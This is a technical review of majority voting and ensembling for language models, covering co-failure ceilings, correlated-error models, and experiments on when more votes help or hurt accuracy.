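*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this rate, written β, to bound the accuracy of any method that returns an answer given by one of the pool's members. That accuracy is at most 1 − β, because when every member is wrong, any answer the method picks is wrong. The bound applies to plain and weighted votes, to routers, which send each question to the model that seems best suited to it, and to cascades, which run a cheap model first and then a stronger one if its answer seems unreliable.

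Chen notes that the ceiling is older than language models and credits Ludmila Kuncheva's work on combining classifiers. The ceiling is coverage measured over a pool of voters who each answer once. A method can exceed it only by producing an answer that no member gave. A model could do this by combining the sound steps from three faulty solutions, and a program could do it by averaging numerical estimates.

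Given this ceiling, the largest possible gain over the best single model is the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus β. In the example, every voter is wrong on 24% of questions, so nine voters can gain at most 19 percentage points, and their majority vote gains 17. Votes in other pools can fall much further short of the maximum, just as a vote among one model's samples can fall far short of coverage.

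Anyone with a set of graded answers can estimate β as the share of questions that every member got wrong. The number of such questions is usually small, so the estimate is rough. If every model fails on 6 of 200 questions, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 6.4%. Chen suggests using the lower end to decide whether a router or a vote is worth building. In this example, that would put the ceiling on accuracy at 98.9%. If even reaching that ceiling would improve on the best model by too little to justify the cost, there would be no reason to build either one.

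### Why pairwise correlations cannot give the co-failure rate

Many studies report only the average correlation between pairs of models. Chen uses an example with three voters to show that this average doesn't determine how often all three fail together. The table below adapts the example to two pools that each answer four questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
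| Wrong voters in pool A | none | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Wrong voters in pool B | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In both pools, each voter is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of voters is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The co-failure rate is 0% in pool A and 25% in pool B, yet the majority is wrong on three questions in pool A and only one in pool B.

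Error rates and pairwise correlations do not fully determine how likely each pattern of right and wrong votes is. Three voters can be right or wrong in eight patterns, whose probabilities must add up to one, so a full description takes seven numbers. The three error rates and three pairwise correlations provide only six. For nine voters, a full description takes 511 numbers, and the error rates and pairwise correlations provide only 45.

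### The Gaussian model and its error floor

To get from pairs to larger groups, researchers have to assume something about the missing numbers. A common choice is a Gaussian model, which gives each voter a hidden score on each question:

score = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ.

Here U and ξ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. On a given question, all voters share U, but each has its own ξ. A voter is wrong if its score falls below a threshold t, which is set to match the required error rate. The hidden correlation ρ determines how much weight U has in the score.

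Turkmen and colleagues use this model to work out the best accuracy that any number of equally good voters can reach on yes-or-no questions. For a given U, the voters err independently, all with the same probability. With unlimited voters, the majority is wrong exactly when that probability exceeds 1/2, which happens when U is below t/√ρ. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, then t = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) for voters with accuracy p, and the error rate can't fall below

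Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ).

For voters who are right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.55, this floor is about 13%. No rule that uses only the votes can do better than majority voting, because the voters are interchangeable and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

The same model underestimates co-failure. It gives each voter some chance of being right however low U is, so the predicted probability that all of them are wrong approaches zero as the pool grows. In a common failure, every voter is wrong, however many there are. Fitting the Gaussian model to the example with 5% common failures gives ρ = 0.29, which reproduces both the error rate and the pairwise correlation. The fitted model then predicts a co-failure rate of 4.1% for three voters, when the true rate is 5.8%, and 0.3% for nine voters, when the true rate is 5.0%. Chen proves that the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate grows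 without limit as voters are added.

The example also has two correlations, 0.17 between the right-or-wrong votes and 0.29 between the hidden scores. Using 0.17 in place of 0.29 makes the predicted co-failure rate far too low. Chen made this mistake in an earlier analysis and calculated the observed rate as 32 times the predicted rate instead of about 2.5 times.

It is less clear whether real models behave like the Gaussian model. Turkmen and colleagues fitted it to 12 models answering yes-or-no medical questions, and it closely matched how often any given number of them failed at once. Chen fitted it to 67 models on MATH-500 and found a co-failure rate of 5.2%, compared with the predicted 2.3%, though this result rests on only 17 problems. The two results are compatible because the gap in Chen's data is absent for pairs and grows with the size of the pool, so it should be smaller for 12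 models. A yes-or-no format also makes it rarer for every model to fail, because a blind guess is right half the time.

### Older results on correlated juries

Jury theorists studied the same problem decades earlier. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) shows that Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated voters if their average correlation is small enough. The variance formula shows why. If the average correlation shrinks to zero as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles at p, and the majority is right whenever p is above 1/2. If the correlation stays at a fixed positive value, the share keeps varying no matter how large the group gets, and the majority's accuracy depends on how the voters come to share errors.

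In 1989, Boland, Frank Proschan and Yung Liang Tong studied one way that voters can come to share errors. In their model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise judges independently, and the leader is as accurate as everyone else. For language models, a misleading document included in every prompt could play a similar role. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the correlation between two voters in this model is f². If voters copy the leader 40% of the time, the correlation is only 0.16.

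When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − f)p. If this exceeds 1/2, the group outvotes the leader as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 1. If it is below 1/2, a large group repeats the leader's mistakes. The boundary for yes-or-no questions is f = 1 − 1/(2p), and Karge gives a condition for any number of options. For voters who are right 76% of the time, the boundary is f = 0.34, or a correlation of about 0.12. Increasing f slightly past this boundary raises the error rate of a very large group from almost zero to 24%.

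The next table compares the three kinds of shared error, with independent voters in the first row. Every voter is wrong 24% of the time, and in the last three rows every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.17.

| How voters share errors | All nine wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Majority wrong with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | below 0.001% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Common failure | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
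| Gaussian model | 0.3% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| Opinion leader | 0.1% | 15.3% | 24.0% |

Among the correlated groups, the one with the highest co-failure rate has the most accurate vote. Its shared errors fall on a few questions that no voter can answer, and its voters are independent and fairly accurate on the rest. When the group has an opinion leader, the voters are almost never all wrong at once, but a narrow majority of them often is. In that case nine votes are more accurate than one, but a very large group is no more accurate than a single voter.

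Results can be more extreme than those in the table, even when the voters' average accuracy and correlation are about the same. If voters are right 93% of the time on half of the questions and 59% of the time on the other half, unlimited voting removes every error. If they are right just under half the time on 31% of the questions and 88% of the time on the rest, unlimited voting is wrong on 31% of the questions, compared with 24% for a single vote.

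## Experiments on one model: where more votes raise accuracy

### The first experiments with self-consistency

Voting among one model's samples should raise accuracy most when the right answer is fairly common and the wrong answers differ from one another. Arithmetic word problems often meet both conditions, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues found large gains on them. They tested Google's UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion), and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most prompts contained a few worked examples, and each model answered every question 40 times. They compared the majority vote with a single answer from greedy decoding.

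On GSM8K, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of the better GPT-3 version from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2's from 4.1% to 7.3%. The vote also helped when PaLM's prompt contained no worked examples, raising its accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%.

Voting mostly raised accuracy less on commonsense questions. PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 95.3% to 96.4% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. It gained more on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps, going from 75.3% to 81.6%. One of these questions asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US Albany. Greedy decoding answered yes, while other samples first named Albany, New York, and correctly answered no. Voting did not help UL2 on puzzles about joining the last letters of four words, where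 the model solved none with either one answer or forty.

A random sample is often less accurate than the greedy answer, so part of the gain from voting only makes up for that loss. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but 19.7% with one random sample. Voting among five samples raised accuracy to 24.9%, and voting among forty raised it to 26.9%. The forty-sample vote beat a single sample by about seven points and greedy decoding by about three.

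### Why wrong answers lose the vote

Any sound method of solving a word problem reaches the same right answer, while mistakes can produce many different wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong samples for the same question agree. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, they agreed 30% of the time on MATH-500, 10% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, and 61% on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. A question with four options has only three wrong ones, so even evenly spread errors would agree 33% of the time, and this model's errors also favoured particular options. This is probably one reason voting tends to help less on multiple-choice questions.

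When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's own probability for that chain of reasoning, adjusted for length, accuracy barely differed from that of a plain count. Without the adjustment, PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The unadjusted probability of a chain is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one short chain can outweigh several longer ones. Althoubi later compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain count after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

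Each voter can also get a different prompt. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times and took a vote over the greedy answers. This vote scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 random samples from a single prompt. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried different prompts in a contest with 50 olympiad-level problems, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and eight attempts per problem. With one prompt for all attempts, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of four prompts, where each prompt suggested a different strategy, solved 40, 40 and 38 problems, within the normal variation between runs.

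Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling already makes the attempts independent, since the estimated correlation between them was negative on every problem measured. These estimates can't support the explanation, because the formula behind them gives −1/(N − 1) for any split vote among N attempts, regardless of how the votes are divided.

### Small models that outvote larger ones

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small model with many votes can beat a larger model that answers once. Its "agents" are separate samples from one model and don't communicate. Forty votes raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama2-13B on GSM8K from 35% to 59%, while Llama2-70B scored 54% with a single answer per question. About 15 votes were enough for the smaller model to match the larger one.

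Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters, so 15 answers from the 13-billion-parameter model take nearly three times as much computation as one answer of the same length from the 70-billion-parameter model, and 40 answers take more than seven times as much. The small model's advantage is that it fits on a cheaper machine.

Li and colleagues also conclude that voting helps more on harder tasks, but this holds only for relative gains. Voting tripled Llama2-13B's score on MATH, from 3% to 9%, but that gain was six percentage points, compared with 24 on GSM8K.

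They then varied difficulty directly with an artificial task for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model had to multiply pairs of whole numbers, add up the products and pick the interval that contained the total. As the range of the numbers grew, the gain from 40 votes first rose and then fell. The theory predicts this, because the model is nearly always right already with small numbers, and with very large ones the right answer is no longer the most common. The gain also grew as the number of products rose from one to eight. More steps give more chances for random slips, which a vote can remove.

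### What voting adds to stronger models

Later studies repeated the comparison on better models. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, took ten samples per question from three open-weight models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, took nine samples per question from the best-performing model in a group that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows their GSM8K results next to the earlier ones. The "errors removed" column gives the gain as a share of the questions the model got wrong with a single answer.

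| Model | Votes | One answer | Vote | Errors removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama2-13B | 40 | 35% | 59% | 37% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama2-70B | 40 | 54% | 74% | 43% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40 | 73% | 85% | 44% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10 | 83.2% | 92.2% | 54% | Oh and Lee |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 92.8% | 94.5% | 24% | Oh and Lee |
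| Llama 3.3-70B | 10 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 24% | Oh and Lee |
| Best of nine models | 9 | 95.7% | 96.7% | 24% | Liu and colleagues |

The gain in points shrinks as models improve, partly because fewer errors remain. The vote also corrects a smaller share of the errors, about two fifths for the older models but only a quarter for the three strongest. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in their number of votes and their baselines. Liu and colleagues also list a temperature of zero in their settings, which would make the nine samples nearly identical and could hide part of the gain.

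Althoubi found that voting removed a similar share of errors for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before each answer. On MATH-500, four such models scored between 94.8% and 96.4% with one sample, and eight votes added 1.1 points on average. Four models that answered without long reasoning scored between 84.4% and 90.2% with one sample and gained an average of 3.5 points. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other tests, most of them harder, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

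Qwen3 can run with long reasoning on or off, so Althoubi compared the two modes in the same network. Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong samples from Qwen3-32B agreed 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. This agreement should make voting less useful, but reasoning also left fewer questions that a vote could get wrong. Across the five tests and two model sizes, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

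On tasks where a model takes a series of actions, such as searching for information, the gain can be just as small. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested votes over three complete runs and found gains of zero to two points.

Tripling the number of runs added at most two correct answers per hundred questions. The study attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit a run to a path that later steps don't correct. Agreement among runs was more useful for deciding which questions to answer. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the system answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

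### Errors that survive the vote

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting also protects a model against badly written questions. They took up to 25 samples from each of six open-weight models (4 to 14 billion parameters) on four sets of mathematics questions. Average accuracy rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25.

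They then altered the questions by inserting random punctuation, adding keyboard slips to important words, or swapping in real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history. With five votes, light punctuation noise made almost no difference to most models. The Wikipedia mistakes lowered accuracy by about eight points whatever the number of votes. Even with 25 votes, these mistakes typically made more than a tenth of the previously correct answers wrong.

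In one altered problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The altered text says she "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model took four to be the number of muffins, subtracted only the three eggs she eats and answered 26. The model generates every sample from the same misspelled text, so if that text makes a misreading likely, the resulting wrong answer can win the vote.

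In medicine, the kind of error matters as well as the number. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, most of them from earlier question sets, and had a radiologist mark the wrong options that could lead to serious harm. They compared greedy decoding with a vote over 20 samples on eight models, though two costly DeepSeek models had only five and three samples.

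| Material given to the model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved reference articles | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| A clinician's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A gain of 0.7 points is between one and two questions out of 200, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The samples agreed too often for a vote to change much. Without reference material, the samples were nearly unanimous on about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after the vote. The clinician's explanation helped far more than voting did, but the clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so the result is an upper limit on what good reference material could achieve.

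### Where the curve flattens

Most of the gain comes from the first few votes. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples because accuracy usually levelled off quickly after that. Alavi and colleagues saw the largest rise between one and five votes and little after ten, and a smaller trial with up to 50 votes showed no further gain. After ten votes, the winning answer is settled on most questions and can still change only where two answers are nearly tied. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that extra votes lower accuracy on questions whose most likely answer is wrong.

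*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares 16 and 32 votes on six tests. With 32 votes, the average score rose from 47.6% to 48.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 54.1% to 55.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the gain came from one test, Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen's score on Countdown rose from 21.7% to 27.0%, while its score on GPQA fell slightly.

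The next table divides the extra calls per question by the gain in percentage points.

| Model and test | Votes | Gain in points | Extra calls per point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, six tests | 1 to 10 | 7.9 | 1.1 | Oh and Lee |
| Six open models, mathematics | 1 to 25 | 11.6 | 2.1 | Alavi and colleagues |
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 1 to 40 | 17.9 | 2.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Four reasoning models, MATH-500 | 1 to 8 | 1.1 | 6.4 | Althoubi |
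| Llama 3.3-70B, six tests | 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 6.9 | Oh and Lee |
| Best of nine models, five tests | 1 to 9 | 1.0 | 7.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six tests | 16 to 32 | 1.2 | 13 | *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* |
| Eight models, radiology without references | 1 to 16 on average | 0.7 | 21 | Wind and colleagues |

At seven extra calls per question for each point of accuracy, getting one more right answer out of 100 questions takes 700 extra calls. Calls also differ in length. GPT-3.5 used about 235 tokens per answer on GSM8K, so its 12-point gain from 40 votes took roughly 760 extra tokens per question for each point. Nine votes in Liu and colleagues' experiment took about 3,850. Reasoning models often write far longer chains, and Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each one.

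More votes can lower the score when the time limit is fixed. In the olympiad contest, Nitarach had five hours on one graphics processor. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b solved 28.3 problems on average with three attempts per problem and 31.0 with eight. In a single run with 32 attempts per problem, it solved only 26, because each attempt had less time.

### Stopping when the leader cannot be caught

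Some votes can't affect the result. If a user plans nine samples and the first five agree, the other four make no difference. More generally, suppose that after t of N samples the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. The leader is certain to win if

v₁ > v₂ + (N − t),

because the runner-up would lose even with all the remaining votes. Henry's seven samples show how strict this rule is. After six of them, 25 leads 40 by three votes to two, but the last sample could still produce a tie, so the rule requires it.

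With nine planned votes, the rule can stop after five at the earliest, so it saves at most four calls. On questions with two possible answers, it uses 5.6 calls on average if each sample is right 90% of the time, and 7.4 if each is right 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on a panel of nine different models, though it works the same way for samples from one model. With the models called in random order, the rule reduced the average number of calls from 9 to 6.32 and left accuracy at 87.01%. The average fell to 5.84 when the models that had most often agreed with the majority on similar questions were called first. About 90% of GSM8K questions needed only five votes, compared with a third of GPQA Diamond questions.

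The early-stopping rule can't change the outcome of a vote. But Liu and colleagues list seven GPQA Diamond questions on which stopping early gave a wrong answer and the full vote gave the right one. This can happen only if the two votes used different answers or the program applied a looser rule.

Cutting the number of samples even further requires some risk of stopping while the wrong answer is ahead. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one method that stops when all the answers in a recent window agree, and others that move samples from questions that look settled to those that don't. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines the votes with the model's confidence in each answer and stops once one answer is probable enough. Over five benchmarks, this reduced the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. *Self-Consistency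 from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once as a computer program, and can stop there if the two answers match.

Checking the vote count after every sample makes it more likely that a lucky early lead will stop the sampling too soon. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews tests that remain valid however often the user checks. Some certify that an answer has more than half of the model's probability, and others that it is the model's most likely answer, but neither kind certifies that the answer is correct.

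Stopping rules reduce the number of samples, but every chain that has started must still run to its end. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) therefore combines early voting with cutting off some chains before they finish. Drawing samples one after another also takes longer than drawing them in parallel. Nitarach's system avoids this delay by starting eight attempts at once and cancelling the rest when four agree. At that point another answer could still tie with the leader but not overtake it.

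### Voting on free-form answers

Two correct programs or summaries rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Li and colleagues instead scored each sample by its total similarity to all the others and returned the one with the highest score. For code, they measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share.

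On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, voting among 40 samples raised accuracy from 67% to 73% for GPT-3.5 and from 24% to 33% for Llama2-70B. For Llama2-13B, which scored 14% with one answer, the paper gives the voted score as 18% in one place and 25% in another. Similar text is an imperfect sign that two programs agree, because changing one character can break a program and programs that share few words can do the same thing.

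Oh and Lee compared three ways of finding the most typical answer among ten. The first measures word overlap. The second puts all ten answers into a new prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent one. The third, which they developed, adds a few trained tokens to the end of each answer, uses the network's response to those tokens as a numerical summary of the answer's meaning, and picks the answer whose summary is closest to the others.

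They tested the methods on questions with short answers, where an ordinary count shows which samples belong to the majority. On MATH with Llama 3.1-8B, the chosen sample was in the majority 64% of the time with a random pick, 71% with word overlap, 72% with the model as judge and 94% with the trained summaries. The judge added 7% to 18% to the running time, depending on the model, and the summaries added less than 1%. But the summaries need training and access to the model's internals.

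On free-form tasks the differences were smaller. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1-8B gave truthful answers 39.9% of the time with one sample. Word overlap raised this to 42.8%, the trained summaries to 43.5% and the judge to 44.2%. The larger Llama 3.3-70B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. The basic version of the trained summaries left this score unchanged, while word overlap lowered it to 81.7% and the judge to 79.9%.

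## Experiments on one model: where more votes level off or do harm

### The first rise-and-fall curves

Chen and colleagues were the first to systematically study how accuracy can rise and then fall with more votes. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four sources: 151 from MMLU's high-school physics section; 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; all 198 from GPQA Diamond; and 500 from AVeriTeC, a set of claims to fact-check. They collected 400 answers to each question and simulated votes of different sizes by sampling from those answers with replacement.

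On AVeriTeC, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. Chen and colleagues separated the easy questions, whose most likely answer is right, from the hard ones and found that more votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones, as the theory of mixed question sets predicts. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. A vote of 25 samples would get the easy claim right at least 96% of the time and the hard claim about 12% of the time.

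They also tried having the model check each answer and discard those it judged wrong before the vote. On the physics questions this reversed the pattern, so that accuracy fell and then rose.

### How temperature changes the result of a vote

Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which makes samples very similar. A higher temperature makes them more varied and can also change which answer is most likely. One probable reason is that many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. If each chain is unlikely on its own, a low temperature makes them all even less likely.

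Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, measured how sampling temperature affects accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. As they raised the temperature, single samples became less accurate, but majority votes with enough samples for the result to stop changing became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. Votes at higher temperatures needed more samples to reach that point, so the best temperature was lower when few samples were available.

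How soon accuracy levelled off depended on the model and the test. Averaged over ten temperatures, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.8% on GSM8K with 10 votes, 91.2% with 20 and 91.4% with 40. The much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B was still improving on MATH, scoring 31.4%, 34.5% and 36.5% with the same numbers of votes.

The same study tested a rule that lowers the temperature during sampling when the two leading answers are close and raises it when one is far ahead. With 40 votes, the rule raised the 1.5B model's average score on MATH from 36.5% to 38.7%, but its score at the best starting temperature rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%. The rule therefore helps mainly when the user has chosen a poor starting temperature.

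### Predicting the best number of votes

If accuracy peaks at some number of votes, a user would like to find that number without running hundreds of samples on every question. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's accuracy on AVeriTeC at six vote sizes between 2 and 100, and the curve closely matched the accuracy they observed at other sizes. They tested predictions of the best number on simulated two-answer questions, and the predictions were exactly right in all 15 settings. But each prediction used 100 questions with 1,000 simulated calls per question, and the simulated sets had only two levels of difficulty, as their formula assumes.

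Real sets have many levels of difficulty, and a few samples per question show little about those levels. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) works out the limits for yes-or-no questions. Two samples on each of many questions with known answers are enough to estimate the average success rate and the average of the squared success rate. In the earlier set, where the model is right with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, these averages are 0.6 and 0.4. A set with these two averages could have an accuracy anywhere from 20% to 100% under unlimited voting.

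Both extremes come from nearly identical question sets. In each, the model is always right on 20% of the questions and right almost exactly half the time on the other 80%. With unlimited votes, the majority answer is right on every question if the model's success rate on that 80% is slightly above one half, but right on only the 20% if it is slightly below.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna used 151 GPQA Diamond questions to test a method based on Chen and colleagues' work. With four or eight samples per question, the method at first seemed to choose a better number of votes than a simple baseline. Bahuguna then repeated the analysis with 20 random draws of those samples and required the result to hold in at least 16. It held in 8 draws with four samples per question and in 14 with eight, so Bahuguna marked the claim as unsupported.

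### Harm on most questions, but not on average

The same paper's main experiment measured how many individual questions voting harms. Bahuguna took 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A question counted as harmed if a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample.

Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and published them before analysing a test group of 151. One prediction was that voting would do harm on at least a third of the questions for both models. In the test group, it did harm on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Three of the 47 exploratory questions were also in the test group by mistake, too few to affect this conclusion.

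| All 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions harmed by voting | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains can be larger than the losses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of three hard questions and a 40% chance on each of two easy ones. Its average accuracy with one sample is 28%. With unlimited votes, it gets the hard questions wrong and the easy ones right, so its average accuracy rises to 40%. Accuracy falls by 20 points on each hard question but rises by 60 on each easy one.

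With four options, a loss can't exceed 50 points, because a right answer that trails a wrong one has a probability below 50%. A gain can reach almost 75 points, because a right answer can lead with a probability barely above 25%. The largest losses and gains in the table are close to these limits.

We should also expect a high share of harmed questions on a test this hard. After 64 votes, the winner is usually the model's most likely answer. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time, so its most likely answer must have been wrong on roughly that share of questions. Voting harms nearly all such questions, except those the model almost never answers correctly, where accuracy has little room to fall. Llama's vote was wrong about 69% of the time, again slightly more than the share of harmed questions. We therefore learn little from the share of harmed questions beyond what we know from the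 vote's error rate. On a test where the vote is right 90% of the time, it could harm only about a tenth of the questions.

The evidence that voting raised Qwen's average accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it did harm. On the 151 test questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with one sample and with 64 votes. The whole gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to about 53%. Llama's accuracy did rise on the test questions, from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its accuracy with one sample was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

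If a user knew the best number of votes for each question, accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates that Qwen could gain 10 to 12 points over one sample, and Llama 11 to 14. To get these gains, a user would have to find the best number without the answer key, which is difficult.

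### Agreement as a warning sign

The simplest signal is how strongly the first few samples agree. Bahuguna drew eight samples per question, returned the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise continued to 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as with 64 votes on every question. This rule used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, but it didn't avoid the harm from more votes. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried improved accuracy meaningfully.

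Part of the problem is the rule's design. It returns a wrong answer if the samples agree on it, and if they disagree on a hard question, it collects more votes, which makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Agreement was also a poor predictor of whether the winning answer was right.

| Share of samples that agreed | Qwen: questions | Qwen: winner right | Llama: questions | Llama: winner right |
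|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Even Qwen's most consistent answers were wrong almost half the time. For Llama, agreement had no visible relationship to accuracy. Its accuracy was lowest in the group with the most agreement, but that group has only 35 questions, and one more correct answer would have raised its accuracy above that of the group with the least agreement.

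Larger models can have the same weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, collected by 53 people in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of runs, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of runs, and its majority was wrong in 36% of those.

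The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more, at 89% on average compared with 82% for the smaller model, but the majority answer was right 48% of the time for both.

Agreement is more informative when a model is usually right. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded each question several times, 60% of the errors stayed at least 80% consistent across the versions, so consistent errors made up about 6% of all answers. If nearly all the right answers were consistent too, a consistent answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for all answers.

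Bahuguna calls agreement's failure an open problem, and other studies explain only part of it. Ding found that some of the agreement on GPQA comes from a model's preference for certain option positions, which can make it repeat the same letter whether or not that letter is right. Althoubi says long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but Bahuguna's two models don't use long reasoning.

A calculation by Althoubi may say more about weak models. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is a and a guess succeeds with probability c, then

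K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

With Llama's accuracy of 27.3% and four options, K is only about 3%, so nearly nine in ten of its correct samples would be lucky guesses. No signal from the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so agreement could not have worked well for Llama. But the calculation doesn't explain why Llama gave the same wrong answer so consistently on 25 of the questions.

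### Uncertainty inside the text

Bahuguna's second rule used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The rule drew four samples and averaged the entropy over every token in them. If the average was low, it returned the leading answer, and otherwise it continued to 64 votes. On the test questions, this scored 31.8% for Qwen and 30.5% for Llama, the same as taking the full vote on every question.

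The rule failed because it was measuring how predictable the model's prose was. Qwen's chains were about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. The answer token barely changed the average entropy, which was 0.2232 over the whole chain and 0.2237 without that token. The entropy at the answer token was much lower, at 0.0536.

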